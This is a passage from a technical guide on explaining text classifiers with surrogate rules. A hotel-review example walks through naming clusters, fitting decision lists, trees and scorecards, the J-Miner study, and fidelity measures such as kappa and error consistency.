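A name is only useful if someone can predict from it which texts the condition will match. People approve of explanations much more readily than they can use them to make predictions. Most of Yu and colleagues' annotators found the chosen cluster relevant in nearly every case. But in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, people who saw only pictures of such clusters guessed a film-review classifier's label correctly 54% of the time, barely better than chance. With the paper's own method of finding concepts, they were right 78% of the time. Feldhus and Kopf describe a similar gap for neurons. In an OpenAI study, one language model described each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and another predicted the neuron's activations from the description. Only about 1,000 descriptions, or 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

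Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) tested clusters of documents this way in *ProxAnn*. Each annotator saw seven documents and 15 keywords from a cluster, wrote a name for it, and then rated how well seven other documents fitted the name. Agreement on these ratings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.55 to 0.71 for clusters of Wikipedia articles, depending on the clustering method, and from 0.31 to 0.37 for summaries of US bills. Agreement reached 0.80 for clusters built from Wikipedia's own categories, so the low figures probably reflect poor clusters more than a confusing task. Hoyle and colleagues found that clusters with low agreement were often too broad or mixed several themes.

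Their annotators had already seen members of the cluster, so they could draw on more than the name. Testing the name alone requires a judge who hasn't:

1. Take sentences from the tuning set, which played no part in choosing the name, and record which ones the software assigns to the cluster.
2. Draw one sample from the cluster, one from the most similar clusters, and one from everything else.
3. Shuffle the sentences and give them to the judge with only the name, asking which ones it fits.
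4. Compute recall, the share of the cluster's members that the judge says fit the name, and precision, the share of all fitting sentences that belong to the cluster.

Suppose the tuning set has 5,000 sentences, and the judge sees the following samples for "complaints about price".

| Source | Sentences | Sampled | Fit the name | Estimated total that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 17 | 200 | 100 | 56 | 112 |
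| Similar clusters | 800 | 100 | 12 | 96 |
| Everything else | 4,000 | 200 | 2 | 40 |

Recall is 56%. Precision, scaled up to the whole tuning set, is 112/(112 + 96 + 40) = 45%. The samples alone give 56/70 = 80%, which is misleading because they contain far more of the cluster than of anything else.

Both failures matter to someone reading the rules, because 44% of the sentences that trigger the condition aren't complaints about price (recall is 56%), and 55% of complaints about price don't trigger it (precision is 45%).

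The owner reads the misjudged sentences and changes the name to "complaints about the room bill, including the rate, billing mistakes and deposits". On fresh samples of the same sizes, the new name fits 91 members, 3 sentences from similar clusters and 1 from everything else. Recall is now 91%, and precision is 182/(182 + 24 + 20) = 81%. The precision estimate is still rough, because each sentence in the sample from everything else represents 20 sentences. If three of them had fitted instead of one, precision would have been 68%.

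Miller and Alexander recommend also naming some random groups, to see how good a name can look when the sentences were grouped by chance. A language model might call 200 random sentences from the tuning set "feedback from hotel guests". This name would have a recall of nearly 100% but a precision of only about 4%, because it fits almost all 5,000 sentences. Judged by recall alone, it would look better than either name for cluster 17.

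A language model can do the judging if the owner picks it carefully. Hoyle and colleagues estimated the probability that a model's ratings were at least as good as those of a randomly chosen human annotator. It was 0.56 on Wikipedia articles and 0.66 on bills for Qwen-3-8B, but only 0.22 and 0.30 for Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size. The owner could have two people judge a few hundred sentences, and use a model for the remaining clusters only if it agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. It's safer to use a different model from the one that wrote the names, because a model may interpret a vague name the same way when judging it as when writing it.

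If no name passes, the cluster may contain several topics, and the owner can split it and name the parts. Splitting cluster 17 into room rates, billing mistakes and deposits would give three conditions that are each easier to name, but would make the set of rules longer. If splitting doesn't help, it's better to leave the cluster out of the rules, or identify it by number and show a random sample of its members, than to use a name that failed the check, because readers will believe it.

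## Fitting a small set of rules to the classifier's predictions

The hotel's owner now has the source classifier's label for every review, and clusters of sentences and phrases whose names have passed the check. The next step is to pick a few clusters and combine them into rules that give the same labels as the classifier.

### From a review to a label

Suppose the test set has 1,000 reviews, and the classifier labels 600 positive and 400 negative. The owner has fitted the decision list below on the building set. All the numbers are invented.

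| Step | Condition | Label | Reviews it decides | Classifier agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | A phrase from "would not return" | Negative | 200 | 190 |
| Rule 2 | A sentence from "dirty room" and none from "praise for staff" | Negative | 180 | 150 |
| Default | Everything else | Positive | 620 | 560 |

An example review reads, "We arrived late. The carpet was sticky and the shower was full of hair. The man at reception couldn't have been kinder." The software first looks for phrases on the "would not return" list, such as "won't be back" or "never again", and finds none. It then computes a vector for each sentence and compares it with the centres of the two sentence clusters, using a threshold of 0.6.

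| Sentence | Similarity to "dirty room" | Similarity to "praise for staff" |
|---|---|---|
| We arrived late. | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| The carpet was sticky and the shower was full of hair. | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| The man at reception couldn't have been kinder. | 0.10 | 0.81 |

The review's three features are therefore 0 for "would not return", 1 for a dirty room and 1 for praise for staff. Rule 1 doesn't fire, and the praise stops rule 2 from firing, so the default labels the review positive. If the guest had added "Never again", rule 1 would have labelled the review negative regardless of the other features.

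The counts in the first table depend on the order of the rules. Rule 2's condition might hold for 250 of the 1,000 reviews, but if 70 of those also contain a "would not return" phrase, rule 1 has already labeled them. Swapping the two rules would change their counts but not the label of any review, because both rules give the same label.

The owner could write the same rules in three other forms:

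- **Boolean formula:** negative if "would not return", or if "dirty room" and not "praise for staff".
- **Tree:** Would not return? If yes, negative. If no, dirty room? If no, positive. If yes, praise for staff? If yes, positive; if no, negative.
- **Scorecard:** 4 points for "would not return", 2 for "dirty room" and −2 for "praise for staff"; negative if the total exceeds 1.

All four forms give the same label for each of the eight possible combinations of features. Some classifiers can't be written in all four forms. Suppose a classifier labels a review negative if it mentions exactly one of "cold" and "beer", because guests complain about cold breakfasts and warm beer but enjoy cold beer. A list, a tree or a formula can express this, but a scorecard can't. Each word alone would need enough points to pass the threshold, so a review with both words would also be labeled negative.

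No published system seems to combine clusters of sentences and clusters of phrases in one set of rules. The closest is T-EBAnO, described in *Trusting deep learning natural language models via local and global explanations*. It explains a prediction by changing sentences, parts of speech or clusters of words in the text to see which affect the prediction. It also analyses many of these local explanations together, but it doesn't produce rules. The hotel example takes its parts from separate lines of work, so there are no published results for the whole combination.

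### How to fit each form

Each form has standard fitting algorithms, and any of these algorithms can fit a surrogate if the owner supplies the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones.

The usual way to learn a decision list is one rule at a time. *Learning from Web*, a review of methods for classifying web pages, describes how RIPPER does this. It splits the texts at random into two parts. On the first part, it keeps adding the condition that gives the most information about the label until the rule makes no mistakes there. It then deletes conditions as long as the rule does no worse on the second part. Finally, it removes the texts the rule covers and starts on the next rule. PART, which Sushil and colleagues used in UNRAVEL, instead takes each rule from a partly built decision tree.

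Later rules apply only to the texts that earlier rules leave undecided. The classifier labels 40% of the hotel's test reviews negative, but only 210 (26%) of the 800 that rule 1 leaves undecided. Those 210 reviews are also the less obvious complaints, which may be why rule 2 agrees with the classifier 83% of the time, compared with 95% for rule 1. Learning one rule at a time doesn't guarantee the best list. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) uses a logic solver to search for the best list at a chosen trade-off between accuracy and size, although its method scales less well than more specialised ones.

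To fit a tree, an algorithm such as CART tries every available question and keeps the one that best separates the labels. It measures how mixed a group of texts is with the Gini index,

$$G=1-p_-^2-p_+^2$$

where $p_-$ and $p_+$ are the shares of negative and positive texts. The index is 0 if all the texts have the same label and 0.5 for an even split. If the building set has the same proportions as the hotel's test set, the index starts at $1-0.4^2-0.6^2=0.48$. Asking about "would not return" creates a group of 20% of the reviews with an index of 0.095 and a group of 80% with an index of 0.387, for a weighted average of 0.329. If no other question gives a lower average, this one goes at the top of the tree, and the algorithm repeats the search within each group.

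Limiting the tree's depth is a simple way to keep it readable. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, fits a surrogate tree to a neural network's predictions in two lines of code and sets the maximum depth to three. Such a tree has at most eight leaves, and reaching a label takes at most three questions.

Short Boolean formulas are easy to find if there are few candidate conditions. Gao and colleagues started with 16 conditions and allowed at most five in a formula. There are 139,776 ways to pick five of the 16 and decide whether each must be present or absent, even before choosing where to put the ANDs and ORs. A computer can search that many, but the same search over 5,000 phrases would be infeasible.

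A decision tree can also be turned into a formula. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which explains classifiers of nodes in a graph, fits a shallow tree to the classifier's predictions. It then uses OR to join all the paths that lead to leaves with the same label, giving one formula per label.

Geng and colleagues started from the on-off patterns of neurons instead. Each distinct pattern among the tweets with a given emotion becomes a clause (a group of conditions joined by AND) in that emotion's formula. If five tweets have the patterns 1111, 1110, 1110, 1101 and 1101, the formula has three clauses. Fifteen neurons allow 32,768 patterns, so the first version of the formula may be little more than a list of the training tweets. Even after the decision tree shortened it, 20 to 38 clauses remained for each emotion in the last layer.

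For a scorecard, the standard method is logistic regression. Let $c(x)$ be the text's list of zeros and ones, and let $y$ be +1 or −1 depending on the classifier's label. The version that Gao and colleagues used finds the weights $w$ and intercept $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_x \alpha_{y}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\,(b+w\cdot c(x))}\big)+\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the score favors the label the classifier didn't predict, and the second penalizes large weights. The factor $\alpha_y$ gives both labels equal total influence, even if one is rare. An owner who only wants the highest overall agreement with the classifier can leave out $\alpha_y$.

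Logistic regression gives weights such as 1.83, which are hard to add up by hand. Rounding them is simple but can change the labels of borderline texts, so the owner should recheck fidelity afterwards. *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes an alternative called SLIM, which uses integer programming to build scoring systems that balance accuracy against the number of conditions.

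### Overlapping conditions and unmatched texts

The forms differ most in what happens when several conditions hold for the same text, or none does.

| Form | Several conditions hold | No condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list | The first matching rule decides | The default decides |
| Tree | The text still follows a single path | The text still reaches a leaf |
| Boolean formula for one label | One true clause is enough | The text gets the other label, unless a clause requires only absences |
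| Scorecard | The weights add up | The intercept decides |
| Unordered rules | Rules may conflict | The text has no label without a default |

A decision list is harder to read than it looks because its rules are ordered. As *Directional Decision Lists* (2015) points out, a rule applies only if every earlier condition was false, so the rules interact in ways the list doesn't show. To understand the tenth rule, a reader has to keep the first nine in mind. The default is the vaguest part. In the hotel example, it labels 620 reviews positive only because neither of the two rules fired. Its full condition is "no 'would not return' phrase, and either no dirty room or some praise for staff".

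Unordered rules avoid this problem because a person can read each one separately, but they can contradict each other. If one rule predicts positive for praise of staff and another predicts negative for a dirty room, the review about the sticky carpet matches both. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) notes that some texts may also match no rule. According to *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022), most methods described as learning unordered rules resolve conflicts between rules by adding a hidden order.

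Another way to settle conflicts is a weighted vote. Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Explaining black-box text classifiers for disease-treatment information extraction*, gave each condition a confidence for its label, added up the confidences of all the conditions that matched a text, and chose the label with the highest total. If nothing matched, they chose the most common label. Suppose "dirty room" has a confidence of 0.85 for negative, while "praise for staff" has 0.75 for positive and "good location" 0.70. A review that matches all three is labelled positive, by 1.45 to 0.85. However, this method counts near-duplicates twice. Adding a "helpful reception" cluster that nearly always appears with "praise for staff" would push many reviews towards positive without any new evidence. A scorecard is less prone to this, because logistic regression fits all the weights together and divides the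 weight between overlapping conditions.

The software can also return nothing when no rule matches. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) adds up confidences in a similar way for rules that extract information from text, but has no default answer. This helps in an audit because it separates texts that the rules explain from texts that would only get the default. In the hotel example, 60 of the 100 reviews on which the list and the classifier disagree got the default.

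### Trees over the phrases of a convolutional classifier

A tree can mimic a text classifier fairly well and still be far too large to read. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) fitted trees to convolutional neural networks. Each network had 150 filters, each of which scored every run of two, three or four words and kept only its highest score. The network's last layers turned these scores into a label. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used the CART algorithm to imitate those last layers with a separate tree for each label, and pruned the trees on a second set of texts.

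They did this for two networks that classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative and two that sorted abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. For each task, they trained one network well and one badly.

| Network | Training texts | Leaves per tree | Depth | Fidelity (average F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, well trained | 100,000 | 2,768–2,769 | 38–45 | 0.85 |
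| Reviews, training stopped early | 100,000 | 3,185–3,203 | 40 | 0.82 |
| Abstracts, well trained | 6,000 | 163–283 | 24–25 | 0.89 |
| Abstracts, trained on narrow topics | 6,000 | 54–132 | 17–29 | 0.84 |

Each tree for the well-trained review network has more than 5,500 nodes (questions and leaves), while the trees for the well-trained abstract network have 325 to 565. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that reviews are the more complex task. They may be right, but the difference in size could come mostly from the amount of data. The review trees were fitted to about 17 times as many texts, and they have one leaf per 36 training texts, compared with one per 21 to 37 for the abstract trees. Refitting the review trees on 6,000 texts would test this.

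Sentiment will probably need large trees, though, because a long review often contains many weak signals in both directions, and a tree is a clumsy way to add them up. For example, a scorecard can express the rule "negative if at least 6 of these 11 complaints are present" with 11 equal weights, but a tree needs 924 leaves, because each sequence of present and absent complaints that settles the answer needs its own path. Cao and colleagues let their trees for film reviews and other texts grow up to 95 questions deep.

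The conditions in these trees are also hard to read. A typical one tests whether a filter's highest score is above 0.25, but the phrase that produces that score varies from text to text. For a review of kitchen tongs, the tree's evidence included the fragment "imagined . The tips".

Even so, the trees helped somewhat to explain single predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed people up to three phrases from a text's path through the tree and asked them to guess the predicted label. Scores ranged from −1 for confident wrong answers to 1 for confident right ones. The trees scored 0.64 on reviews and 0.51 on abstracts, compared with 0.12 and 0.29 for random phrases. When people had to tell the well-trained network from the badly trained one, the trees scored −0.05 and −0.13, no better than random phrases.

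### J-Miner

J-Miner (August 2026) is the most detailed recent study of how few conditions a rule set needs. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, separately for each of nine tasks and extracted rules from each resulting classifier in five steps.

1. At every token of the text and in each of the upper layers, translate the classifier's vector into words from its own vocabulary, and keep the three highest-scoring words. The translation estimates how the vector would affect the last layer, then applies the model's usual output step.
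2. Pool these words over all tokens and layers, leaving out any that name the task or its labels, such as "spam". Each remaining word becomes a variable, which is on if the word turned up anywhere in the text's vectors and off otherwise.
3. Drop variables that are on in fewer than 3% of texts.
4. Rank the rest by how differently they behave in texts with different predicted labels.
5. Fit rules to the classifier's labels, using the top 16 variables.

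The score in step 4 is the trigger-rate gap,

$$\Delta(v)=\big|\Pr(v\text{ on}\mid f(x)=1)-\Pr(v\text{ on}\mid f(x)=0)\big|$$

If the variable "dirty" is on in 50% of the reviews that the hotel's classifier labels negative and 5% of those it labels positive, its gap $\Delta(v)$ is 0.45. Gao and colleagues prove that the best rule using only the variable $v$ agrees with the classifier on $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Delta(v)$ of the texts, if both labels count equally. For "dirty", the agreement is 72.5%, the average of 50% on negative reviews and 95% on positive ones.

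A variable can be on even if its word isn't in the text. For the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the variable "amazing" is on because of the vector at "soooo". The scorecard adds points for "amazing" but subtracts more for "bad" and "worse", so it labels the tweet negative, as the classifier does. If a variable is off, that means only that the readout didn't produce its word, so "NOT bad" in one of the Boolean rules doesn't mean something was good.

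The table gives fidelity on held-out texts for the six two-label tasks. The word-only baseline is a scorecard that Gao and colleagues built the same way from 16 words that literally appear in the texts.

| Task | 1 variable | Boolean rule, up to 5 conditions | Scorecard, 16 variables | Scorecard, 16 literal words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 95.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Formality | 83.3% | 94.0% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
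| Toxicity | 77.8% | 89.5% | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Film reviews | 76.0% | 83.3% | 89.5% | 69.8% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 69.8% | 81.8% | 84.3% | 62.3% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% | 66.3% |
| Average | 76.7% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 71.7% |

A single variable agrees with the classifier 76.7% of the time on average, more often than 16 literal words do. It's almost enough by itself for spam but close to useless for sarcasm, where always giving the more common label would agree with the classifier 54.8% of the time.

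These results hold for several models. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on four of the tasks with six models from four families. The scorecards' fidelity ranged from 77.3% to 95.3% and was always at least 11.5 points above that of the literal words. Two other ways of reading the vectors worked slightly better on average but gave conditions that were harder to name. The scorecards' advantage over literal words was smaller on tasks with more than two labels, and it almost vanished on a hate-speech task with three labels (66.0% against 65.3%).

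The word-only baseline is weak. Few words appear in at least 3% of short texts, and only 24 did in the sarcasm data, which consists of headlines. The variable "bad" can also be on for "awful" or "dreadful", so it is more like a cluster than a word. The comparison therefore shows that conditions covering many wordings work better than single words, but not that those conditions have to come from inside the classifier. Clusters from a separate encoder, with the same number of conditions, would test that better.

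### What J-Miner's variables respond to

When a variable was on, its word appeared in the text only 9.8% of the time on average, ranging from 1.5% for toxicity to 27.0% for formality. This may be because the variables capture meaning, which would be encouraging. But it may also be because the classifier has already partly computed its prediction, and "hate" is the word the readout produces when that prediction is "toxic". In that case, the rules would match the classifier partly because their conditions already contain its prediction, much like the signs in UNRAVEL.

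Gao and colleagues have some evidence against the second explanation. Scorecards built from the lowest layer they used reached 83.0% to 89.0% fidelity on tweets, film reviews and toxicity. The label read directly from that layer matched the classifier's final answer only 54.7% to 60.3% of the time. However, they read the label at the end of the prompt, while the scorecards' variables come from the tokens of the text itself, which might already encode the classifier's answer. When they ignored tokens without letters or digits, fidelity fell from 84.3% to 80.5% for tweets and from 90.5% to 84.7% for toxicity. A comma is not hateful in itself, so whatever the readout found there must have reflected other parts of the text.

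They also tested whether the words linked to a variable affect the classifier. For each text, they took the variable that contributed most to the scorecard's total, deleted the words where the readout had found it, and checked whether the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted. In one toxic comment, the readout had found the variable "hate" at "dark" and "shameless", and deleting those two words flipped the classifier's label. Across the six tasks, the score moved in the predicted direction 61% of the time, compared with 48% when they deleted the same number of random words. The difference was largest for toxicity (21 points) and smallest for sarcasm (7 points). The words linked to the variables therefore matter more than random ones, but the prediction still failed in about four out of ten cases. The test also left out more than a third of the texts, for example when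 it would have deleted at least half of the words.

The rules can run without the classifier's vectors if the small separate model described earlier predicts the 16 variables from the text. That model got all 16 right for only 18.4% of texts and averaged 3.7 errors per text. Yet the scorecards agreed with the classifier more often when they used these predictions (91.1%) than when they used the variables' true values (88.8%). The errors helped because 86% of the changes they caused in the scorecard's total were towards the classifier's label.

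The small model seems to have partly learned to recognise the label and set the variables to match it. This is clearest for sarcasm. When Gao and colleagues also trained the small model on the classifier's verdicts, fidelity rose from 75.0% to 89.3%, but the match with the real variables had an F1 score of only 0.363. Even the version trained only on the variables benefited from the classifier's verdicts, because they chose its final checkpoint by its agreement with the classifier. An owner who trains a model to detect the conditions should therefore check each condition separately rather than rely on the fidelity of the final labels.

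### Why refitting to the true labels changed so little

The scorecards gave the same wrong label as the classifier on 66.2% of its mistakes, compared with matching about 90% of its correct labels. Because there are only two labels, random guessing would match half of the mistakes. The word-only scorecards matched 50.9%, about the same as chance.

Refitting the weights to the true labels barely changed the number of matched mistakes or the average fidelity (88.7% instead of 88.8%), probably for two reasons. First, the two fits used nearly the same labels. The classifier's labels differ from the true ones on just 8.5% of the held-out texts, and probably on fewer of the texts used for fitting, because three-quarters of those were the classifier's own training texts. Second, a scorecard with 16 weights can't make exceptions for individual texts. A harmless comment that activates "hate" and "absolutely"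 will score as toxic under any sensible weights, whether it was labeled harmless or toxic in the fitting data.

Many of the classifier's mistakes seem to occur on texts that have the usual signs of the wrong label. The rules repeat these mistakes because of the conditions they use, and it hardly matters which labels are used to fit the weights. The remaining third of the mistakes must depend on something the 16 variables miss, which no choice of weights would recover.

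### Choosing the number of conditions

Finding the smallest rule set that reaches a chosen fidelity is NP-hard, by the earlier set-cover argument. The obvious shortcut can fail, as in the following example. Suppose six reviews are negative, and three conditions never hold for a positive review.

| Condition | Negative reviews where it holds |
|---|---|
| Dirt | 1, 2, 3 |
| Price | 4, 5, 6 |
| Rude staff | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

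Picking the most useful condition first means starting with rude staff, which covers four reviews. Covering reviews 1 and 6 then takes both of the other conditions, so all three are used, although dirt and price alone would have been enough. This is easy to see with three conditions, but J-Miner had between 521 and 6,550 candidates per task, which allow at least $10^{30}$ different sets of 16. No known method always finds the best set without a search that can become impractically long.

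The shortcut often does well in practice. When Gao and colleagues tried every pair of variables, the best pairs averaged 82.1% on held-out texts, compared with 81.1% for the top two in their ranking. For three of the tasks, they also proved how many variables a scorecard needs to reach 90% fidelity on the building set: one for spam, two for toxicity and three for formality. The proof accounts for the rare variables they had dropped by limiting how much each could help. A condition that holds in 3% of texts can change the label of at most 3% of all texts, so adding it can't raise fidelity by more than three points. The hotel's owner can use the same limit to decide whether a rare cluster is worth adding.

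Since the true minimum usually can't be found, the practical method is to fit rule sets of several sizes and plot fidelity against size. The results for J-Miner's scorecards were as follows.

| Variables | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six tasks | 76.7% | 81.1% | 85.0% | 87.1% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 91.3% |
| SMS spam | 95.0% | 96.7% | 98.0% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
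| Toxicity | 77.8% | 86.0% | 88.8% | 88.5% | 90.5% | 90.7% | 90.8% |
| Sarcasm | 58.3% | 63.7% | 69.5% | 71.8% | 75.0% | 78.7% | 82.8% |

Four variables are enough for spam, and fidelity for toxicity improves little beyond 16. For sarcasm, fidelity is still rising at 64 variables, which suggests that this classifier's behaviour doesn't reduce to a short set of conditions of this kind. The Boolean rules, with up to five conditions, averaged 86.0% fidelity, between the scorecards with four variables and those with eight. Their lower fidelity than the 16-variable scorecards therefore seems to come mostly from having fewer conditions, not from using AND and OR.

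Small changes along such a curve mean little. For toxicity, the apparent drop between four and eight variables is a difference of two texts out of 600. A fidelity of 90% measured on 600 texts has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so it is reasonable to choose the smallest rule set whose fidelity is within about one standard error of the best. The owner should make this choice using the curve from the tuning set, not the test set.

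How we measure the size of a rule set also matters. In *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) argue for counting the total conditions across all rules, because methods that minimise the number of rules tend to produce a few very long ones. For example, two rules with ten conditions each are harder to read than five rules with two conditions each.

A per-class count can also understate the size of an explanation when there are many classes. Moradi and Samwald sorted short medical passages into eight classes and measured how well their explanations matched BioBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text. Fidelity rose from 0.698 with 10 conditions per class to 0.890 with 50, which can mean 400 conditions in total. At every size, their method did better than a decision set with the same number of rules per class, whose fidelity rose from 0.633 to 0.805.

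A larger rule set isn't always more faithful to the classifier's labels, especially if a different method produced it. When Geng and colleagues compared methods on telescope data, one older method needed about 392 clauses to reach 87.4% fidelity, while theirs reached 90.8% with six.

Suppose that, for the hotel, going from three conditions to eight raises fidelity on a tuning set of 1,000 reviews from 90% to 93%, and going from eight to 20 raises it to 93.5%. The first five added conditions make the rules match the classifier on 30 more reviews, while the next 12 add only five more. Somebody has to name, test and remember each condition, so it makes sense for the owner to stop at eight.

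## Measuring how often the rules agree with the classifier

The hotel's owner scores the decision list by running it on the 1,000 test reviews and comparing its labels with the classifier's. Every measure of agreement on labels is calculated from four counts.

| | List: negative | List: positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: negative | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Classifier: positive | 40 | 560 | 600 |
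| Total | 380 | 620 | 1,000 |

### Agreement on labels

Raw fidelity is the share of reviews that get the same label from both, which is (340 + 560)/1,000 = 90.0%. Another 1,000 reviews would give a slightly different figure. An approximate 95% interval for a share $\hat p$ measured on $n$ texts is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.900 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{1000}} = 0.900\pm 0.019$$

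or 88.1% to 91.9%. With only 100 test reviews, it would run from 84.1% to 95.9%. The interval allows only for luck in which reviews ended up in the test set.

The simplest baseline gives every review the classifier's most common label, "positive", and agrees with the classifier on 60% of the reviews. The rule list agrees on 90%, an improvement of 30 percentage points out of a possible 40.

Cohen's kappa makes a different correction. It asks how often the two would agree if each kept its own proportions of labels but handed them out at random. The classifier labels 40% of reviews negative and the list labels 38% negative, so the expected agreement is

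$$p_e = 0.40\times0.38 + 0.60\times0.62 = 0.524$$

Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the list covers:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.900-0.524}{1-0.524}\approx 0.79$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement. A kappa of 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would give, and a negative value is worse than chance.

Macro-F1 scores each label separately and then averages the scores. For the negative label, it counts the 340 matches, the 40 reviews that only the list labels negative and the 60 that only the classifier does:

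$$F_1=\frac{2\times340}{2\times340+40+60}=0.872$$

The same calculation for the positive label gives 0.918, and the average is about 0.895.

### Rare labels

These measures give similar impressions of the hotel's list because its two labels are fairly balanced, but they diverge when one label is rare. Suppose another classifier flags 20 of 1,000 reviews as urgent safety complaints. One set of rules flags none, while another flags 20, ten of which the classifier also flags.

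| | Rules that never flag | Rules that find half |
|---|---|---|
| Raw fidelity | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.49 |
| F1 for "urgent" | 0 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.74 |

Raw fidelity can't distinguish useless rules from rules that find half of the urgent reviews.

Kappa can even reverse a ranking based on raw agreement. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automatic judges of whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. The judges agreed 56.5% of the time on one kind of case, with a kappa of 0.06, and 50.9% of the time on another, with a higher kappa of 0.11. With balanced labels, high agreement and high kappa go together. In *Pothen* (2026), a study of whether AI models can tell where a cultural object comes from, 89.46% agreement gave a kappa of 0.787, both almost the same as the hotel's figures.

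An agreement rate based on only a few rare cases is imprecise, whichever formula is used. If the rules find 10 of 20 urgent reviews, the rate is 50%, give or take 22 points. The owner can collect another 200 reviews that the classifier flags as urgent and report separately how many of them the rules find. Adding those reviews to the main test set would distort the overall figure, because urgent reviews would be far more common there than in practice.

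### Agreement rule by rule

The owner should also report how much each rule decides and how often the classifier agrees with it.

| | Coverage | Precision | 95% interval for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1: "would not return" | 20.0% | 95.0% | 92% to 98% |
| Rule 2: "dirty room", no "praise for staff" | 18.0% | 83.3% | 78% to 89% |
| Default: positive | 62.0% | 90.3% | 88% to 93% |

Coverage here is the share of reviews that the rule decides, and precision is how often the classifier agrees on those reviews. Overall fidelity is the average of the precisions, weighted by coverage:

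$$0.20\times0.950+0.18\times0.833+0.62\times0.903=0.900$$

A rule that seldom fires can therefore disagree with the classifier often without lowering overall fidelity much. If rule 2 agreed only half the time, overall fidelity would still be 84%.

### Agreement on the classifier's errors

Suppose someone now checks the true labels and finds that the classifier was wrong on 80 of the 1,000 reviews. The list gave the same wrong label on 40 of those 80.

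| Classifier | Reviews | Same label from the list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 920 | 860 | 93.5% |
| Wrong | 80 | 40 | 50.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90.0% |

With two possible labels, the list is correct when it agrees with a correct label from the classifier or disagrees with a wrong one. That makes 860 + 40 = 900 correct labels, so the list's accuracy is 90.0%, the same as its rate of agreement with the classifier.

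Only the 80 reviews that the classifier gets wrong can show whether the rule list describes the classifier or the task, because on every other review the classifier's label matches the true label. If the list agreed with the classifier as often on these 80 reviews as on the rest, it would repeat about 75 of the errors, but it repeats 40. The list therefore seems mostly to describe what makes a hotel review positive or negative, which the classifier has also learned, and much less the classifier's own peculiarities. An auditor who relied on the list would miss half of the errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image classifiers with people, also concentrates on errors, because when both are nearly always right, their agreement is weak evidence that they work in the same way.

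The list repeats 40 of the classifier's 80 errors, but it would repeat only about eight if its own mistakes fell at random. Error consistency measures this overlap beyond chance by applying Cohen's kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong, instead of to the labels. The list and the classifier are both right or both wrong on 90% of reviews, and chance would give 0.92 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 83.6%. Error consistency is therefore (0.900 − 0.836)/(1 − 0.836) = 0.39.

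The list can repeat the classifier's errors without working like the classifier, because some reviews would mislead almost any method. For example, a simple rule would miss the complaint in "What a treat to share our room with a family of mice". A fairer test would check whether the list repeats more of the classifier's errors than rules fitted to the true labels do.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that error consistency also has a limit that depends on accuracy. Rules that are right only 80% of the time can't score above 0.52 against this classifier, even if they repeat all its errors, because they make so many others. The measure is undefined if neither the rules nor the classifier makes any errors. Because there are only 80 errors, the 50% in the table has a wide interval, roughly 39% to 61%.

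With more than two labels, the rules and the classifier can both be wrong but choose different labels. For example, the classifier might label a positive review "mixed" while the rules label it "negative". *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (2024) therefore proposes another measure, misclassification agreement. For the cases that both systems get wrong, it compares how often they choose the same wrong label with how often they would do so by chance.

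### Agreement on probabilities

Labels also leave out how confident the classifier is. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same label, as Burger (2026) notes in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*. Rules that treat a borderline review and an obvious one alike can therefore have high fidelity without showing the owner which predictions would flip easily.

A decision list can return probabilities too. For each rule, the owner averages the classifier's probabilities over the building-set reviews that the rule decides. Suppose this gives a probability of "negative" of 0.93 for rule 1, 0.78 for rule 2 and 0.12 for the default. If $g(x)$ is the list's probability for a review and $f(x)$ is now the classifier's, the average squared disagreement is

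$$D(g,f)=\mathbb{E}\big[(g(x)-f(x))^2\big]$$

The Brier score, a standard penalty for probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0). If the classifier's probabilities were exactly right, $D$ would be the extra Brier penalty expected from using the list instead. For example, if the classifier gives 0.9 and the list gives 0.7, the expected penalties are 0.09 and 0.13. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 0.2 gap between the two probabilities.

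A number like 0.06 is hard to judge alone, so Burger compares it with the disagreement of a reference forecast $r$, such as the same constant for every text:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{D(g,f)}{D(r,f)}$$

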